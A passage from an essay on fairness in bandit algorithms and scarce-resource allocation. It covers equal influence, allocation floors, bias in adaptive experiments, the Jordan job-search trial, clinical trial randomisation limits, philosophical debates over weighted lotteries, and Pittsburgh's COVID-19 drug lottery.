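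In the paper, each of the N agents controls 1/N of the probability and must assign it to the arm with the highest mean reward for that agent. An agent with several such arms can divide its share among them. An arm's probability is the sum of the shares it receives. In the timetable example, this again gives 60% to evenings and 40% to mornings. The paper scores other policies by the fraction of the probability that agents can assign in this way. An even split scores 0.9, since the evening clients can place only 50 of their 60 percentage points, and holding every session in the evening scores 0.6.

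Equal influence and Nash welfare can disagree when a compromise is possible. Suppose one agent gets 1 from the first arm and 0.99 from the second, while another gets 0 from the first and 1 from the second. Nash welfare always chooses the second arm, giving the agents 0.99 and 1. Equal influence requires an even split between the arms, which raises the first agent's reward by 0.005 to 0.995 and halves the second agent's reward to 0.5.

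The paper accepts results like this because it holds that a good second choice can't make up for having no say, and that respecting everyone's influence requires giving up some reward. That is hard to accept when everyone would prefer the compromise. Suppose the charity could also offer afternoon sessions, which give every client a 70% chance of benefiting. Maximizing Nash welfare would mean offering afternoons every week. Equal influence would still require the 60/40 split, because afternoons are nobody's first choice, so both groups would do worse, with chances of 60% and 40%. If the clients could vote on the timetable, they would presumably pick afternoons.

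The paper also proves that equal influence can be incompatible with the largest total and with equal outcomes. In its example, one agent benefits only from the first arm and all the others benefit only from the second, which is worth more to each of them. With ten agents, and rewards of 0.5 for the first agent and 1 for the others, the three aims lead to very different policies:

| Aim | First arm | Second arm | First agent's expected reward | Each other agent's expected reward | Total |
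|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 10% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 8.15 |
| Largest total | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Equal outcomes | 67% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.33 |

To learn a policy with equal influence, the system keeps a list of each agent's possible favourites and removes an arm once its confidence interval falls entirely below that of the agent's best arm so far. It then maximises the product of the agents' chances of getting an arm on their lists, and occasionally tries an arm at random. Regret here is the number of rounds in which any agent's list is wrong. The bound on regret rises steeply when an agent's two best arms are nearly equal, so the system may take many rounds to learn which is better, even though the difference hardly matters to the agent.

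In experiments on 7,776 artificial problems with known mean rewards, policies with equal influence achieved 97% of the largest possible total on average. Nash welfare achieved almost 100% but scored only 0.82 for influence. The paper also used real votes from 50 people who ranked four options, assigning rewards of 0.9, 0.63, 0.37 and 0.1 to their first to fourth choices. Here, policies with equal influence achieved 90% of the largest total. Maximising the total scored only 0.38 for influence, and Nash welfare scored 0.76.

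Equal influence therefore seems to reduce total reward fairly little, at least when rewards fall steadily from each person's first choice to the last. The experiments provide less evidence about its effect on equality. In the artificial problems, even the policy with the largest total reward scored 0.97 out of 1 for equality, so this measure hardly distinguishes the policies.

The experiments also did not measure whether anyone felt the process was fair. The system infers each agent's favourite from its rewards, and the agents never state a preference or argue for one. The woman in court wanted the judge to hear her evidence, and she might not have been satisfied with a 1/N share of a lottery assigned on her behalf.

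## What fairness rules cost in reward and in knowledge

In the timetable example, the Nash solution helps 52 clients in an average week, while evening sessions alone would help 60. That loss of eight clients a week would continue even if the charity knew exactly what everyone wanted. Other fairness rules reduce reward only while the system is learning. The two losses can look alike in a short programme but differ greatly over a long one. Accepting some of the loss also gives the system information, because an ordinary bandit algorithm learns very little about the arms it neglects.

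### Losses that never stop

Suppose the charity already knows the success rates. Any fixed division of places then has a simple cost:

loss per place = sum over the weaker arms of (share × gap)

Under a floor, the best policy gives each weaker arm exactly its minimum and the best arm everything else. The loss per place is therefore the sum of each weaker arm's floor times its gap, which is 0.05 with 10% floors. When shares are proportional to success rates, the loss is 0.3125 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.14.

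| Rule, with success rates known | Shares of the three groups | Successes in 10,000 places | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit | 100%, 0%, 0% | 7,000 | 0 |
| Never favour a worse arm | 100%, 0%, 0% | 7,000 | 0 |
| 10% floors | 80%, 10%, 10% | 6,500 | 500 |
| 20% floors | 60%, 20%, 20% | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Shares proportional to success rate | 43.75%, 31.25%, 25% | 5,625 | 1,375 |
| Equal shares | 33.3% each | 5,333 | 1,667 |

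Proportional shares earn only slightly more reward than equal ones. In general, the gain per place is the variance of the arms' mean rewards divided by the average of those means, so it is large only when the arms differ a lot. A steeper merit function would lose less reward but also leave less for the weaker groups.

The formula also gives a smaller loss when the groups' success rates are closer. If the second group's success rate were 0.69, its 10% floor would lose only ten successes in 10,000 places, compared with 650 at a rate of 0.05. Adding more weak arms increases the loss too. With one arm at 0.7 and ten at 0.4, floors of 5% lose 0.15 successes per place, and proportional shares lose about 0.26.

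### Losses that fade

The rule against favouring a worse arm doesn't reduce the number of successes in the table because the best policy obeys it. A charity that has to learn the rates does lose successes under the rule at the start. FairBandits loses about 550 successes over the roughly 3,300 places it shares out equally, compared with roughly 109 for a standard UCB algorithm over 10,000 places.

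After that, FairBandits loses almost nothing more. At 10,000 places its total loss is slightly higher than that of 10% floors, but from about 11,000 the floors have lost more. By 100,000 places the floors have lost 5,000 successes and FairBandits still about 550. The starting phase can be much longer with more arms, because its length grows with the cube of the number of arms, k. The loss from strictly protecting early clients also grows with the number of arms, by a factor of k^(q/2), but that loss per client shrinks as the programme grows.

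### Why adaptive data mislead

A system that shifts places towards whatever looks best also determines which results it collects, and this distorts even a simple average. Suppose the second group's true success rate is 0.5, and the charity gives it a second place only if the first person succeeds. Half the time the first person fails and the observed success rate stays at 0. A quarter of the time both people succeed and it is 1, and a quarter of the time only the first succeeds and it is 0.5. The expected observed rate is 0.375, which is below the true rate. This happens because an early failure ends data collection, so no later result can offset it, while an early success is followed by another result that may lower the average.

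The opposite error affects the winning arm. E20, a draft international guideline on adaptive trials published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, warns that when the treatment with the largest estimated effect is picked, that estimate will on average be too high. *Algorithms for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* reports that Thompson sampling can bias estimates and increase both false positives and false negatives.

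Estimates for neglected arms are also imprecise because they rest on few results. Under the UCB formula, the charity's third group gets about 156 of 10,000 places, so its estimated success rate has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points. A 10% floor gives the group 1,000 places and cuts the margin to three points.

### Weighting results by their probability

If the system chooses at random and records the probabilities, inverse-probability weighting can remove the bias. It counts each result in inverse proportion to the chance its arm had of being chosen at that moment.

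Suppose the second group always gets the first place. Its chance of getting the second place is 80% if the first person succeeds and 20% if not. A success in the second place then counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 if the first person succeeded and 1/0.2 = 5 if not. A place that goes to another group counts as zero. The estimate is the total divided by two, the number of places.

| First person | Second place | Probability | Simple average | Weighted estimate |
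|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Goes to another group | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails | Person fails | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails | Person succeeds | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Succeeds | Goes to another group | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Succeeds | Person fails | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Succeeds | Person succeeds | 0.20 | 1 | 1.125 |
| Expected value | | | 0.425 | 0.5 |

The weighted estimate is right on average because the rare successes that follow a bad start get extra weight to make up for all the places the group did not get. It can still be far off in a single run, as with the estimate of 2.5, which is impossible for a success rate. Smaller probabilities make this worse. A minimum chance of 5% limits the weight on any result to 20, while a chance of 0.1% would allow a weight of 1,000.

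The method doesn't work with UCB1, which gives every group a probability of either one or zero. FAIR-LEARN and reserved places have the same drawback whenever the data so far determine the choice. An *ex ante* floor supplies the probabilities that the weighting needs. *Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure to Inferior* (2026) notes that in medicine, random choice also keeps doctors from knowing the next assignment, knowledge that could influence whom they enrol.

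Weighting also deals with changes over time, which the FDA's draft treats as perhaps the most worrying problem for response-adaptive trials. For example, a trial of 1,000 patients might compare two equally effective treatments while better background care raises the recovery rate from 40% to 60% halfway through. The trial splits the first 500 patients evenly, then, after a lucky early lead, gives treatment A to 400 of the other 500. On average, A ends with 340 recoveries among 650 patients, or 52%, and B with 160 among 350, or 46%. A looks better only because more of its patients came late. Weighting each recovery by the inverse of the patient's chance of getting the treatment they received gives an average of 50% for both.

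### Job-search support in Jordan

A field experiment in Jordan put these ideas into practice, and Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *An adaptive targeted field experiment*, report the results. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, enrolled 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians who were looking for low-skilled work in three cities in 2019. About 60% were women and only 2% had a wage job. Each person got one of four things:

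- a cash grant of 65 dinars, about $92, with advice to spend it on looking for work
- information about job interviews and workers' legal rights
- a "nudge", consisting of a planning calendar, a video and text-message reminders
- no support beyond the four dinars and short leaflet that everybody received

The researchers wanted to help the participants and also to measure all the treatments well. Their Tempered Thompson Algorithm picked one of the four options at random with probability 20% and otherwise followed Thompson sampling, so each option had at least a 5% chance at every assignment. The algorithm ran separately for 16 types of participant, defined by nationality, sex, education and work experience, but used results from each type to improve its estimates for the others.

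Caria and colleagues prove that the loss per participant settles at the sum of each treatment's floor times its gap, averaged over the types of participant, the same formula as for the charity. They chose the 5% floor for its effect on precision. With 4,000 expected participants, it would leave at least about 200 people on each treatment, so the standard error of a comparison between two treatments (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be at most five percentage points. They calculate that a treatment that got only its minimum share would have a standard error about twice as large as under an even split.

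The algorithm learned whether each person had a wage job from a short phone call six weeks after they enrolled. It had no results for the first six weeks, so it gave everyone an equal chance of each option. It then assigned more people to the nudge until about the twentieth week, when it slowly reversed. In the final week the overall shares were still close to 25% each, but they had moved further for some types of participant. In that week, almost 60% of less educated Syrian women with no work experience were getting cash.

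The table shows employment among the Syrians. The last three columns give the change in percentage points compared with those who got no extra support:

| Time since enrolment | Employed without extra support | Cash | Information | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2.7% | +1.3 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Two months | 9.1% | +5.2 | +4.7 | +3.5 |
| Four months | 5.2% | +3.8 | +1.9 | +0.3 |

None of the six-week differences was statistically significant. Cash had a significant effect at two months (p = 0.017) and at four months (p = 0.027), though the evidence is weaker after a correction for testing three treatments. No treatment raised employment among the Jordanians.

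Adapting to six-week employment achieved very little because no treatment changed it much. Caria and colleagues estimate that the algorithm raised employment by 0.2 percentage points compared with equal shares, or about eight people out of 3,770. They also report a gain of one percentage point from targeting, but that figure compares two hypothetical policies, one giving each type of participant its best treatment and the other giving everybody the same one. The uncertainty ranges for the two policies overlap.

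They then simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had learned from the two-month survey instead. Employment was 11.2% without support, 12.4% with equal shares and 13.4% with the algorithm, so adapting nearly doubled the gain over no support. The simulation assumes the study's estimates are the true effects, so it shows how well the method can do with a good target.

The experiment shows that a learning algorithm can allocate by a poor measure of merit. The algorithm followed the outcome it was given, which missed most of the benefit. Caria and colleagues suspect that refugees were less willing to mention informal jobs to the stranger who made the six-week call than to the staff who had enrolled them. Later surveys could detect the benefit of cash because every treatment kept enough participants for a comparison. The 5% floor was not really tested, since most shares never fell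 near it, but a pure Thompson sampler with a stronger and equally misleading signal could have left the cash grant almost unmeasured.

### Limits on allocation in clinical trials

Trial statisticians have developed several ways to restrain adaptive designs in response to the same problems. Granholm, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials*, describe two. One sets minimum and maximum allocation probabilities. The other, called softening, raises the probabilities to a power between 0 and 1 and rescales them to add up to one. With a power of 0.5, probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% become about 59%, 26% and 15%. Unlike a minimum probability, softening still gives very little to a treatment whose probability has fallen almost to zero.

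They also recommend a burn-in, an initial period with no adaptation, so that the trial doesn't react to early luck. Their other advice depends on the design:

- With two treatments, equal or only mildly adaptive allocation may be best.
- With more than two and no common control, either approach may work well.
- With several treatments compared against one control, they suggest a higher and possibly fixed share for the control, with adaptation among the rest.

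The control arm matters most because every other treatment is compared with it. The protocol for *INCEPT*, a trial platform for intensive care, generally sets the control's share at each other arm's share multiplied by the square root of the number of other arms. With four new treatments, a third of patients would get the control and a sixth would get each of the others. *StratosPHere 2*, a trial of two drugs for a lung-artery disease, guarantees its placebo arm a minimum share. Its formula raises a patient's chance of getting placebo when the placebo group falls behind the larger of the two drug groups, much as a virtual queue raises the priority of an arm that has received fewer rounds than its guaranteed share.

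In practice, these limits are common but far from universal. Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, reviewed 65 trials that planned to adapt their allocation, beginning with the 1985 ECMO trial. About half restricted the allocation. Most of those fixed the control arm's share, and only eight set minimum or maximum shares for each arm. Far more trials, 88%, used a burn-in, typically for about a fifth of the patients.

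Wilson and colleagues found no trial that assigned more patients to treatments judged ineffective, but only 14 of the 64 reports of results allowed a clear comparison. Only eight of the 64 adjusted for changes over time, so many of the trials may have the kind of bias described in the example with improving care.

The FDA's draft sets no numerical floor. It advises changing the allocation only once or a few times during a trial, and it discourages rules that fix the next assignment in advance. It also gives a reason for minimum shares, which is that an adaptive trial may collect too little data on a somewhat less effective but safer treatment that might be the better choice overall.

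The method also needs quick results. Granholm and colleagues cite a suggestion that follow-up should last less than a quarter as long as recruitment. Recruitment in Jordan took nearly ten months, so an outcome measured at two months would have met this standard, but one measured at four months would not have.

### When a floor pays for itself

A floor can increase total successes if the alternative is a system that doesn't explore. Suppose the charity coaches one person from each group, then uses the greedy rule and breaks ties at random. In 21 runs out of 100, early bad luck shuts out the first group, which lowers the average over all runs by at least 480 successes per 10,000 places. In another nine runs out of 100, all three people fail and the rule settles permanently on whichever group succeeds first, which lowers the average by about 120 more. The greedy rule therefore loses at least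 600 successes on average, compared with 500 for 10% floors plus a small loss as the system corrects early mistakes.

A 10% floor isn't worthwhile compared with a good learning algorithm, because it keeps exploration at the same rate while the information becomes less valuable. After a million places with 10% floors, the charity would have measured the third group's success rate to within 0.3 percentage points and lost 50,000 successes.

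Change over time is a better reason to keep exploring. After a million places, the UCB formula implies that the charity tries its third group only about once in every 40,000 places, so it could be very slow to notice if the group started to do well. A floor of 0.1% would give the group one in every 1,000 places, and floors of that size for both weaker groups would lose only five successes in every 10,000 places. The system would also have to give recent results more weight. If it had 1,000 old results with a success rate of 0.4, and the true rate rose to 0.9, the overall average would not pass 0.7 until it had 1,500 new results.

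A larger floor is easiest to justify when many people outside the programme will rely on the results. An experiment with 4,000 jobseekers may guide support for hundreds of thousands of refugees, and a small trial may determine how hospitals treat a disease for years. Caria and colleagues add that if the participants are especially vulnerable, their welfare should count for more and the experiment should explore less. They suggest continuing only while the expected benefit to participants and the gain in precision outweigh the cost.

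A floor set to gain knowledge can therefore be small, or it can end once the main question is settled, as a burn-in does. The charity's 10% floors are a hundred times the 0.1% that would be enough to watch for change. Almost all of the reward lost to these floors is given up to provide more places for the second and third groups, and the charity learns little it could use from the extra results.

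## Whether people are owed a share, a chance or a result

Whether a floor is justified depends partly on whether the charity owes the second and third groups anything. If it owes them nothing, the floor is a gift to them that deprives first-group applicants who would have succeeded. But if it does owe them something, it would wrong them by giving the first group everything. The philosopher John Broome developed an influential theory of what people are owed when there isn't enough for everyone.

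### Claims and other reasons

Broome divides the reasons for giving someone a good into claims, which are duties owed to that person, and other reasons, which may still be strong. A hospital might give its last dose to a nurse because she will go on to treat others. That is a good reason, but it doesn't give her a claim to the dose.

Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome lets claims come from several sources, including needs, rights and debts of gratitude. Not every need creates a claim. A cook who needs an onion has no claim on most people who own onions, but may have one on a neighbour he has helped in the past.

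On this theory, fairness requires the distributor to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) gives the example of Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40. He should pay Abram 10 and Benvolio 30, so that each gets half of what he is owed.

Romeo can divide money, but a doctor can't usefully divide a single dose between two patients. If their claims are equally strong, giving the dose to one patient fully satisfies that claim and leaves the other wholly unsatisfied. Broome proposes a lottery with equal odds, because he thinks a chance at the dose is a substitute that partly satisfies each claim. If one claim is twice as strong as the other, that patient's chance should be twice as large. A lottery is still only second best, because the two patients end up treated unequally. Broome's main argument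 for his theory is that it explains why a lottery is fairer than simply handing the dose to one of them.

Fairness is only one consideration among several. Suppose a doctor can treat either one patient or two others, and all three have equal claims. Treating nobody would be the only perfectly fair option, but the doctor should still treat someone, because the benefit outweighs the unfairness.

### One place and 10,000 places

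Suppose the charity has one place left and three applicants, one from each group. If their claims are equally strong, it should draw lots with equal chances, and it can expect 0.53 successes. If it thinks that a person's claim grows in proportion to the chance of success, it should weight each applicant's chance in the draw by their group's success rate, which raises the expected number to 0.56. Giving the place to the first-group applicant without a draw would raise it to 0.7. Broome's theory doesn't determine how strong each claim is, or how many expected successes to give up for fairness.

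With 10,000 places and 10,000 applicants in each of the three groups, the charity can divide the places almost equally, 3,333 to a group, and no longer needs a lottery to be fair to the groups. The applicants are in the same position as before, since nobody can use a third of a place. One in three gets coaching and the other two get nothing, so each of them had only a chance. A platform with 10,000 tasks can do better for a crowd-worker, because it can give the same worker a real portion of the work.

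The charity must also decide what the claims are claims to. Piller's example is whether a hospital should favour the young over the old. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have the stronger claim. If sick people simply have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference. The same question changes the charity's shares a great deal:

| What the applicants have a claim to | First group (0.7) | Second group (0.5) | Third group (0.4) | Successes in 10,000 places |
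|---|---|---|---|---|
| A place, all claims being equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5,333 |
| A place, with strength in proportion to success rate | 43.75% | 31.25% | 25% | 5,625 |
| The same chance of success as everyone else | 24.1% | 33.7% | 42.2% | 5,060 |

### Whether a chance satisfies a claim

A patient who loses a fair lottery gets no more medicine than one the doctor ignored. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, concludes that a chance of treatment doesn't satisfy a claim to treatment, even partly. He also argues that the chance isn't an extra good, because its value is already part of the treatment's expected benefit and adding it would count that value twice. He would normally give the treatment directly to whoever has the strongest claim. He argues that exact ties are rare, so a lottery used only to break ties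 would seldom be needed.

Defenders of lotteries reply with cases in which the claims are nearly equal. Jansen and Wall (2021), in *Weighted Lotteries and the Allocation of Scarce Medications for Covid-19*, imagine one dose and two patients, Allie with a 60% chance of benefiting and Belinda with a 50% chance. They argue that if equal claims deserve equal chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance at all.

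Fumagalli considers a similar case, in which claims of 51 and 49 would give the weaker claimant a 49% chance in a lottery and none under direct allocation. He answers that this drop is unfair only if one already assumes that fairness requires proportional chances. He is right that the example can't prove the principle, but his own view has the awkward result that a difference too small to matter to either patient decides who gets the resource. Defenders of merit-based shares make the same complaint about ordinary bandits when two groups succeed at rates of 0.70 and 0.69.

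### Whether anyone can measure claims

A doctor who runs a weighted lottery has to know how much stronger one patient's claim is than another's, while a doctor who treats the strongest claimant only has to know who that is. Fumagalli cites critics who think the right weights are almost impossible to calculate. Designers of merit-based bandits face the same problem, because choosing a steeper merit function can halve the second group's share of places.

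*Fairness and randomness in decision-making* argues that people's claims to a good depend partly on the criteria an institution adopts for allocating it. Those criteria may sort people into a few categories, which are much easier to rank and weight than positions on a continuous scale. It adds that a lottery may be the best compromise even if some people end up in the wrong category.

Errors can also do more harm under direct allocation than under proportional shares. If the charity wrongly ranks a group with a rate of 0.69 above one with 0.70, direct allocation sends every place to the wrong group. Under proportional shares, the same mistake moves each group's share by less than one percentage point. The difficulty of measuring these rates is therefore a reason to distrust exact weights, but at least as strong a reason to distrust a rule that gives everything to the top-ranked group.

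### Whether it is fair to give nobody anything

Broome's principle concerns only how people are treated relative to each other. Under it, Romeo would treat his creditors just as fairly if he paid them 5 and 15 and kept 20, or if he paid them nothing. Piller accepts this and thinks it matches some real complaints. Two children who disagree about a Sunday outing may each prefer staying at home to a coin toss the other might win, and rival firms may each want the government to withhold a grant only one can have.

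Broome avoids the absurd conclusion by adding a separate requirement, outside fairness, that people should satisfy claims. Wintein and Heilmann prefer to build this requirement into fairness. They distinguish absolute claims, which call for full payment whatever happens to others, from notional claims, which are claims to a part that depends on everyone else's claims. Abram has an absolute claim to his 20. Anna worked one day a week and Beta three on a project worth 20. Their individual claims are notional, and nothing is wrong if Anna gets only 5. Together, though, they have an absolute claim to the whole 20.

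They require the distributor to satisfy absolute claims as far as possible first, and then to respect proportion as far as that allows. Suppose the charity has 60 places and has promised 30 each to two partner organisations, but regards one promise as three times as binding as the other. Strict proportion would give 30 places to one partner and 10 to the other, and leave 20 empty. Their rule gives each partner its full 30.

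This account seems better for allocators such as the charity. If donors paid for 10,000 places for jobseekers, the applicants together have an absolute claim to all of them, and the charity can't become fairer by leaving places empty.

### Five people or one

Much of the argument about lotteries goes back to John Taurek's 1977 paper "Should the Numbers Count?". In his case, six people will die without a drug. One, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five, but Taurek denied that there is any duty to do so. He argued that each death is worse for the person who dies, but nobody suffers five deaths. He thought the owner of the drug could choose freely, and said he would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

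The main alternatives are to save the greater number outright and to hold a lottery in which each group's chance depends on its size:

| Policy | Chance for each of the five | David's chance | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Lottery in proportion to numbers | 83% | 17% | 4.33 |
| Save the five | 100% | 0% | 5 |

T. M. Scanlon argued for saving the five without adding up deaths. When there is one person on each side, their claims balance. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the second person can object that their presence made no difference, so the rescuer gave their life no weight. The extra person should therefore break the tie in favor of the larger group.

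This objection is strong against the coin but weaker against a proportional lottery, in which the newcomer raises that side's chance from a half to two thirds. *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* (Saunders, 2009) argues that Scanlon's objections don't refute weighted lotteries. One way to run such a lottery is to pick one of the six people at random and save that person along with anyone who can share the drug. *A New Taurek Problem* attributes a lottery of this kind to Jens Timmermann, who holds that individuals should count, not their numbers.

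If n people are on one side and one is on the other, a proportional lottery also loses less than one life on average compared with always saving the larger group. The lottery saves (n² + 1)/(n + 1) lives on average instead of n, a loss of (n − 1)/(n + 1). With a million people against one, a coin toss would save nearly 500,000 fewer lives on average than always saving the larger group.

Critics deny that David is entitled to any chance. Hirose, in *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007), argues that rescuers should distribute the good of being saved, not the chance of it, and that they can respect David equally without giving him a chance. Adams, in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, contends that proportional lotteries themselves fail to show everyone equal respect. Supporters generally present these lotteries as a compromise. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka,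 in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, describe them as balancing comparative fairness, which concerns how people fare relative to each other, against absolute fairness, which takes into account how many people can be saved.

In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness.

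The charity's choice resembles the rescuer's, but here the individual losses differ in size. A first-group applicant who misses a place loses a 0.7 chance of success, and a second-group applicant loses a 0.5 chance. Even someone who refuses to add up losses across people therefore has a reason to favour the first group. That reason is modest, and the 200 successes the charity loses by moving 1,000 places to the second group don't make any one applicant's loss larger.

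### Pittsburgh's drug lottery

Hospitals had to settle these questions in the spring of 2020, when remdesivir, an early treatment for COVID-19, was scarce. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) set out a weighted lottery. The hospital first divides the number of courses by the number of eligible patients it expects, which gives the baseline chance. It then adjusts each patient's chance. With 25 courses for 100 patients, the odds are:

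| Patient | Multiplier | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No special category | 1 | 25% |
| Lives in a highly disadvantaged area | 1.25 | 31% |
| Essential worker | 1.25 | 31% |
| Both of these | 1.5 | 38% |
| Likely to die within a year from another condition | 0.5 | 13% |
| Likely to die within a year, and either an essential worker or from a disadvantaged area | 0.75 | 19% |

Staff draw a number from 1 to 100 for each patient, once only, and offer the drug if the number is no higher than the patient's percentage. A separate team runs the draw so that doctors can argue for their own patients, and the team doesn't know patients' names, ages, sex or race. Patients can appeal if the team has put them in the wrong category, but not because they object to the categories.

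The policy gives a different reason for each weight. Patients from poorer areas got better odds because the epidemic's death rates were higher there, at 242 per 100,000 in very high-poverty populations against 104 in low-poverty ones. The Pennsylvania Department of Health, whose guidance proposed the same method, argued that reducing such inequities shows equal respect for everyone. Essential workers, who included bus drivers and shop staff as well as nurses, got priority because others depended on them and because society owed them something for the risks they ran. Patients close to death from another illness got lower odds because they stood to benefit less.

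In Broome's terms, these weights mix claims with other reasons. A bus driver has a claim to what society owes for the risks of the job, but the driver's usefulness to others is not a claim. On Broome's theory, usefulness should be weighed against fairness in the final decision and shouldn't change the odds that fairness requires. Jansen and Wall, who defend such lotteries, accept that the best version may not be the fairest.

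*A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* (White, McCreary and colleagues, 2022) describes a lottery run in 21 hospitals over 24 days, when there were 55 courses of the drug for 93 eligible patients. Compared with an unweighted lottery, the weights raised the average chance of treatment from 48% to 57% for patients from disadvantaged areas and from 47% to 60% for essential workers, and lowered it from 42% to 26% for those near the end of life. With so few patients, the weights had no statistically clear effect on who actually received the drug. The supply also ran out for the last three days of the shortage, so patients in the lottery then had no chance of getting it.

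The state's rules didn't allow hospitals to consider race, but White and colleagues hoped that priority for poorer areas would help Black patients, 68% of whom lived in such areas, compared with 33% of White patients. The lottery gave the drug to 61% of Black patients and 59% of White patients. Studies elsewhere had found that Black patients were less likely to get COVID-19 drugs, so this was an improvement. But White and colleagues point out that equal access doesn't narrow an existing gap in death rates.

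In a later lottery in the same health system, winning did not always lead to treatment. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* reports that Black patients who were allocated the drug were less likely to receive it, even though the scheme included transport and home injections.

The weights are the easiest part to criticize. Pittsburgh gave essential workers 1.25 times the baseline chance, while Jansen and Wall, in an illustration with marbles drawn from an urn, give them 60 marbles to an ordinary patient's ten. They say that no set of weights is uniquely correct, so a hospital needs a fair and open process to choose one. They also rule out some weights, such as priority for people who can pay. This is sensible, but the weights are then justified largely by the process, and a patient who had no part in it may find the result just as arbitrary.

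There are two further objections to giving people with poor prospects lower odds. First, each patient's own doctor judged whether the patient would die within a year, which White and colleagues acknowledge could introduce bias or error. Second, poor prospects may reflect past injustice. Jansen and Wall note that if a patient benefits less because the health system neglected her earlier, favouring those who benefit most makes the injustice worse. In Pittsburgh, 14% of Black patients and 6% of White patients were in the end-of-life category, though the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

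The hospitals also adjusted the lottery as evidence emerged. When remdesivir appeared to help patients on ventilators less, they halved those patients' chances. A bandit algorithm would similarly have moved the drug away from them, but the hospitals didn't cut their chances to zero. The University of Pittsburgh's slides, *Mitigating Inequities with a Weighted Lottery to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications*, list knowledge of the drug's effects as a secondary benefit of the lottery, since random draws with known odds make a natural experiment.

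### What each bandit rule assumes

Someone who aims only to maximise total benefit doesn't need the idea of a claim. On this view, an applicant the charity turns away has no complaint if the place did more good elsewhere.

A designer who sets the same floor for every arm, whatever its results, assumes that an arm's claim to be served doesn't depend on the benefit. This fits an advertiser's contract well, because the advertiser has an absolute claim to a fixed amount. It also suggests that if a site has promised 2,000 and 6,000 appearances but has only 4,000, it should deliver 1,000 and 3,000, as Romeo should with his debts.

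A 20% floor for the charity's groups is harder to interpret. If the groups had equal claims to places, proportional satisfaction would give each a third, not 60%, 20% and 20%. The floor makes sense if each group has a claim to a limited amount and the remaining places go where they bring the most benefit, or if the charity has compromised between fairness and total benefit. Either way, the choice of 20% needs a justification.

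Merit-based shares have the same form as Broome's formula, with expected reward treated as the source of people's claims. That is plausible for the charity, where the reward is the applicant's own chance of finding a job, but much less plausible when the reward goes to someone else. An employer gains most from the best-qualified candidate, but the philosopher Brian Carey argues that this doesn't explain why that candidate should get the job over others who are qualified enough. He thinks all sufficiently qualified candidates have an equal moral claim to meaningful work, and that justice often requires a lottery among them.

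Joseph and colleagues' rule against favouring a worse arm is closer to Fumagalli's position than to Broome's. The strongest claimant may take everything, and the system draws lots only while it can't tell who that is. *Lottery or Triage?* describes similar advice to doctors, in influential guidance from 2020 that recommended random allocation among COVID-19 patients with similar prognoses. The chains that slow FairBandits could be a problem for doctors too. They may be unable to distinguish a 60% chance of survival from 55%, or 55% from 50%, and yet be sure that 60% is better than 50%. They then have to either draw lots among all three patients or put a cut-off between two they can't tell apart.

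Nash welfare and the other p-means depend only on how well people do, or can expect to do, not on what they are owed. They avoid the problem in Broome's theory that leaving everyone with nothing can count as fair, because taking a benefit from one person and giving it to nobody never raises the score. But they leave out promises, so two workers who would gain equally from a task count the same even if the platform has guaranteed work to only one of them.

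### Who holds the claim

Since a claim is a duty to somebody, an arm can have one only if the decision-maker could wrong somebody by passing it over. In many bandit problems, that person is not the arm:

| Arm | Who may hold a claim | What the claim is to |
|---|---|---|
| A crowd-worker | The worker | A portion of the tasks |
| A group of applicants | Its members, or the group together | Places |
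| A paid advert | The advertiser | The appearances in the contract |
| A song or video | Its maker, perhaps | Exposure |
| Men or women as the audience for a housing advert | The individual viewers | Information about homes |
| A drug in a trial | The patients | Good treatment |

Guaranteeing a drug a minimum share of patients does nothing for anyone with a claim, unless the extra data help patients. With a housing advert, women as a group may receive their full share of impressions while some women's claims go unmet, because a few women could see the advert many times and others not at all.

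Groups are the hardest case. If each applicant holds a claim, the group is only a way of counting applicants, and its share should grow with its membership. Splitting the charity's first group in half should then change nothing, but under the merit formula it raises that group's total share. If the group itself holds the claim, as Wintein and Heilmann allow, its size may matter less, but the charity could satisfy the claim by serving the same few members again and again. A group that has suffered discrimination may have a claim of its own, for instance to a fair share of opportunities it was denied in the past. Its members would still need a rule for which of them gets a place, and for a single place that rule would again be a ranking or a lottery.

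## How people respond to minimum shares

If the charity's groups have a claim to some of its places, a minimum share is justified whether or not anybody notices it. But a minimum share meant to preserve trust has to change how people feel or behave. Researchers have tested for these effects mostly with short games in which a computer or robot divides turns or help between players.

### Floors in a game of Tetris

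Claure and colleagues tested minimum shares directly. They recruited 290 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept data from 282. Each participant played Tetris with a partner on a shared board, aiming for the highest joint score. The instructions said that a robot would decide who controlled the falling pieces.

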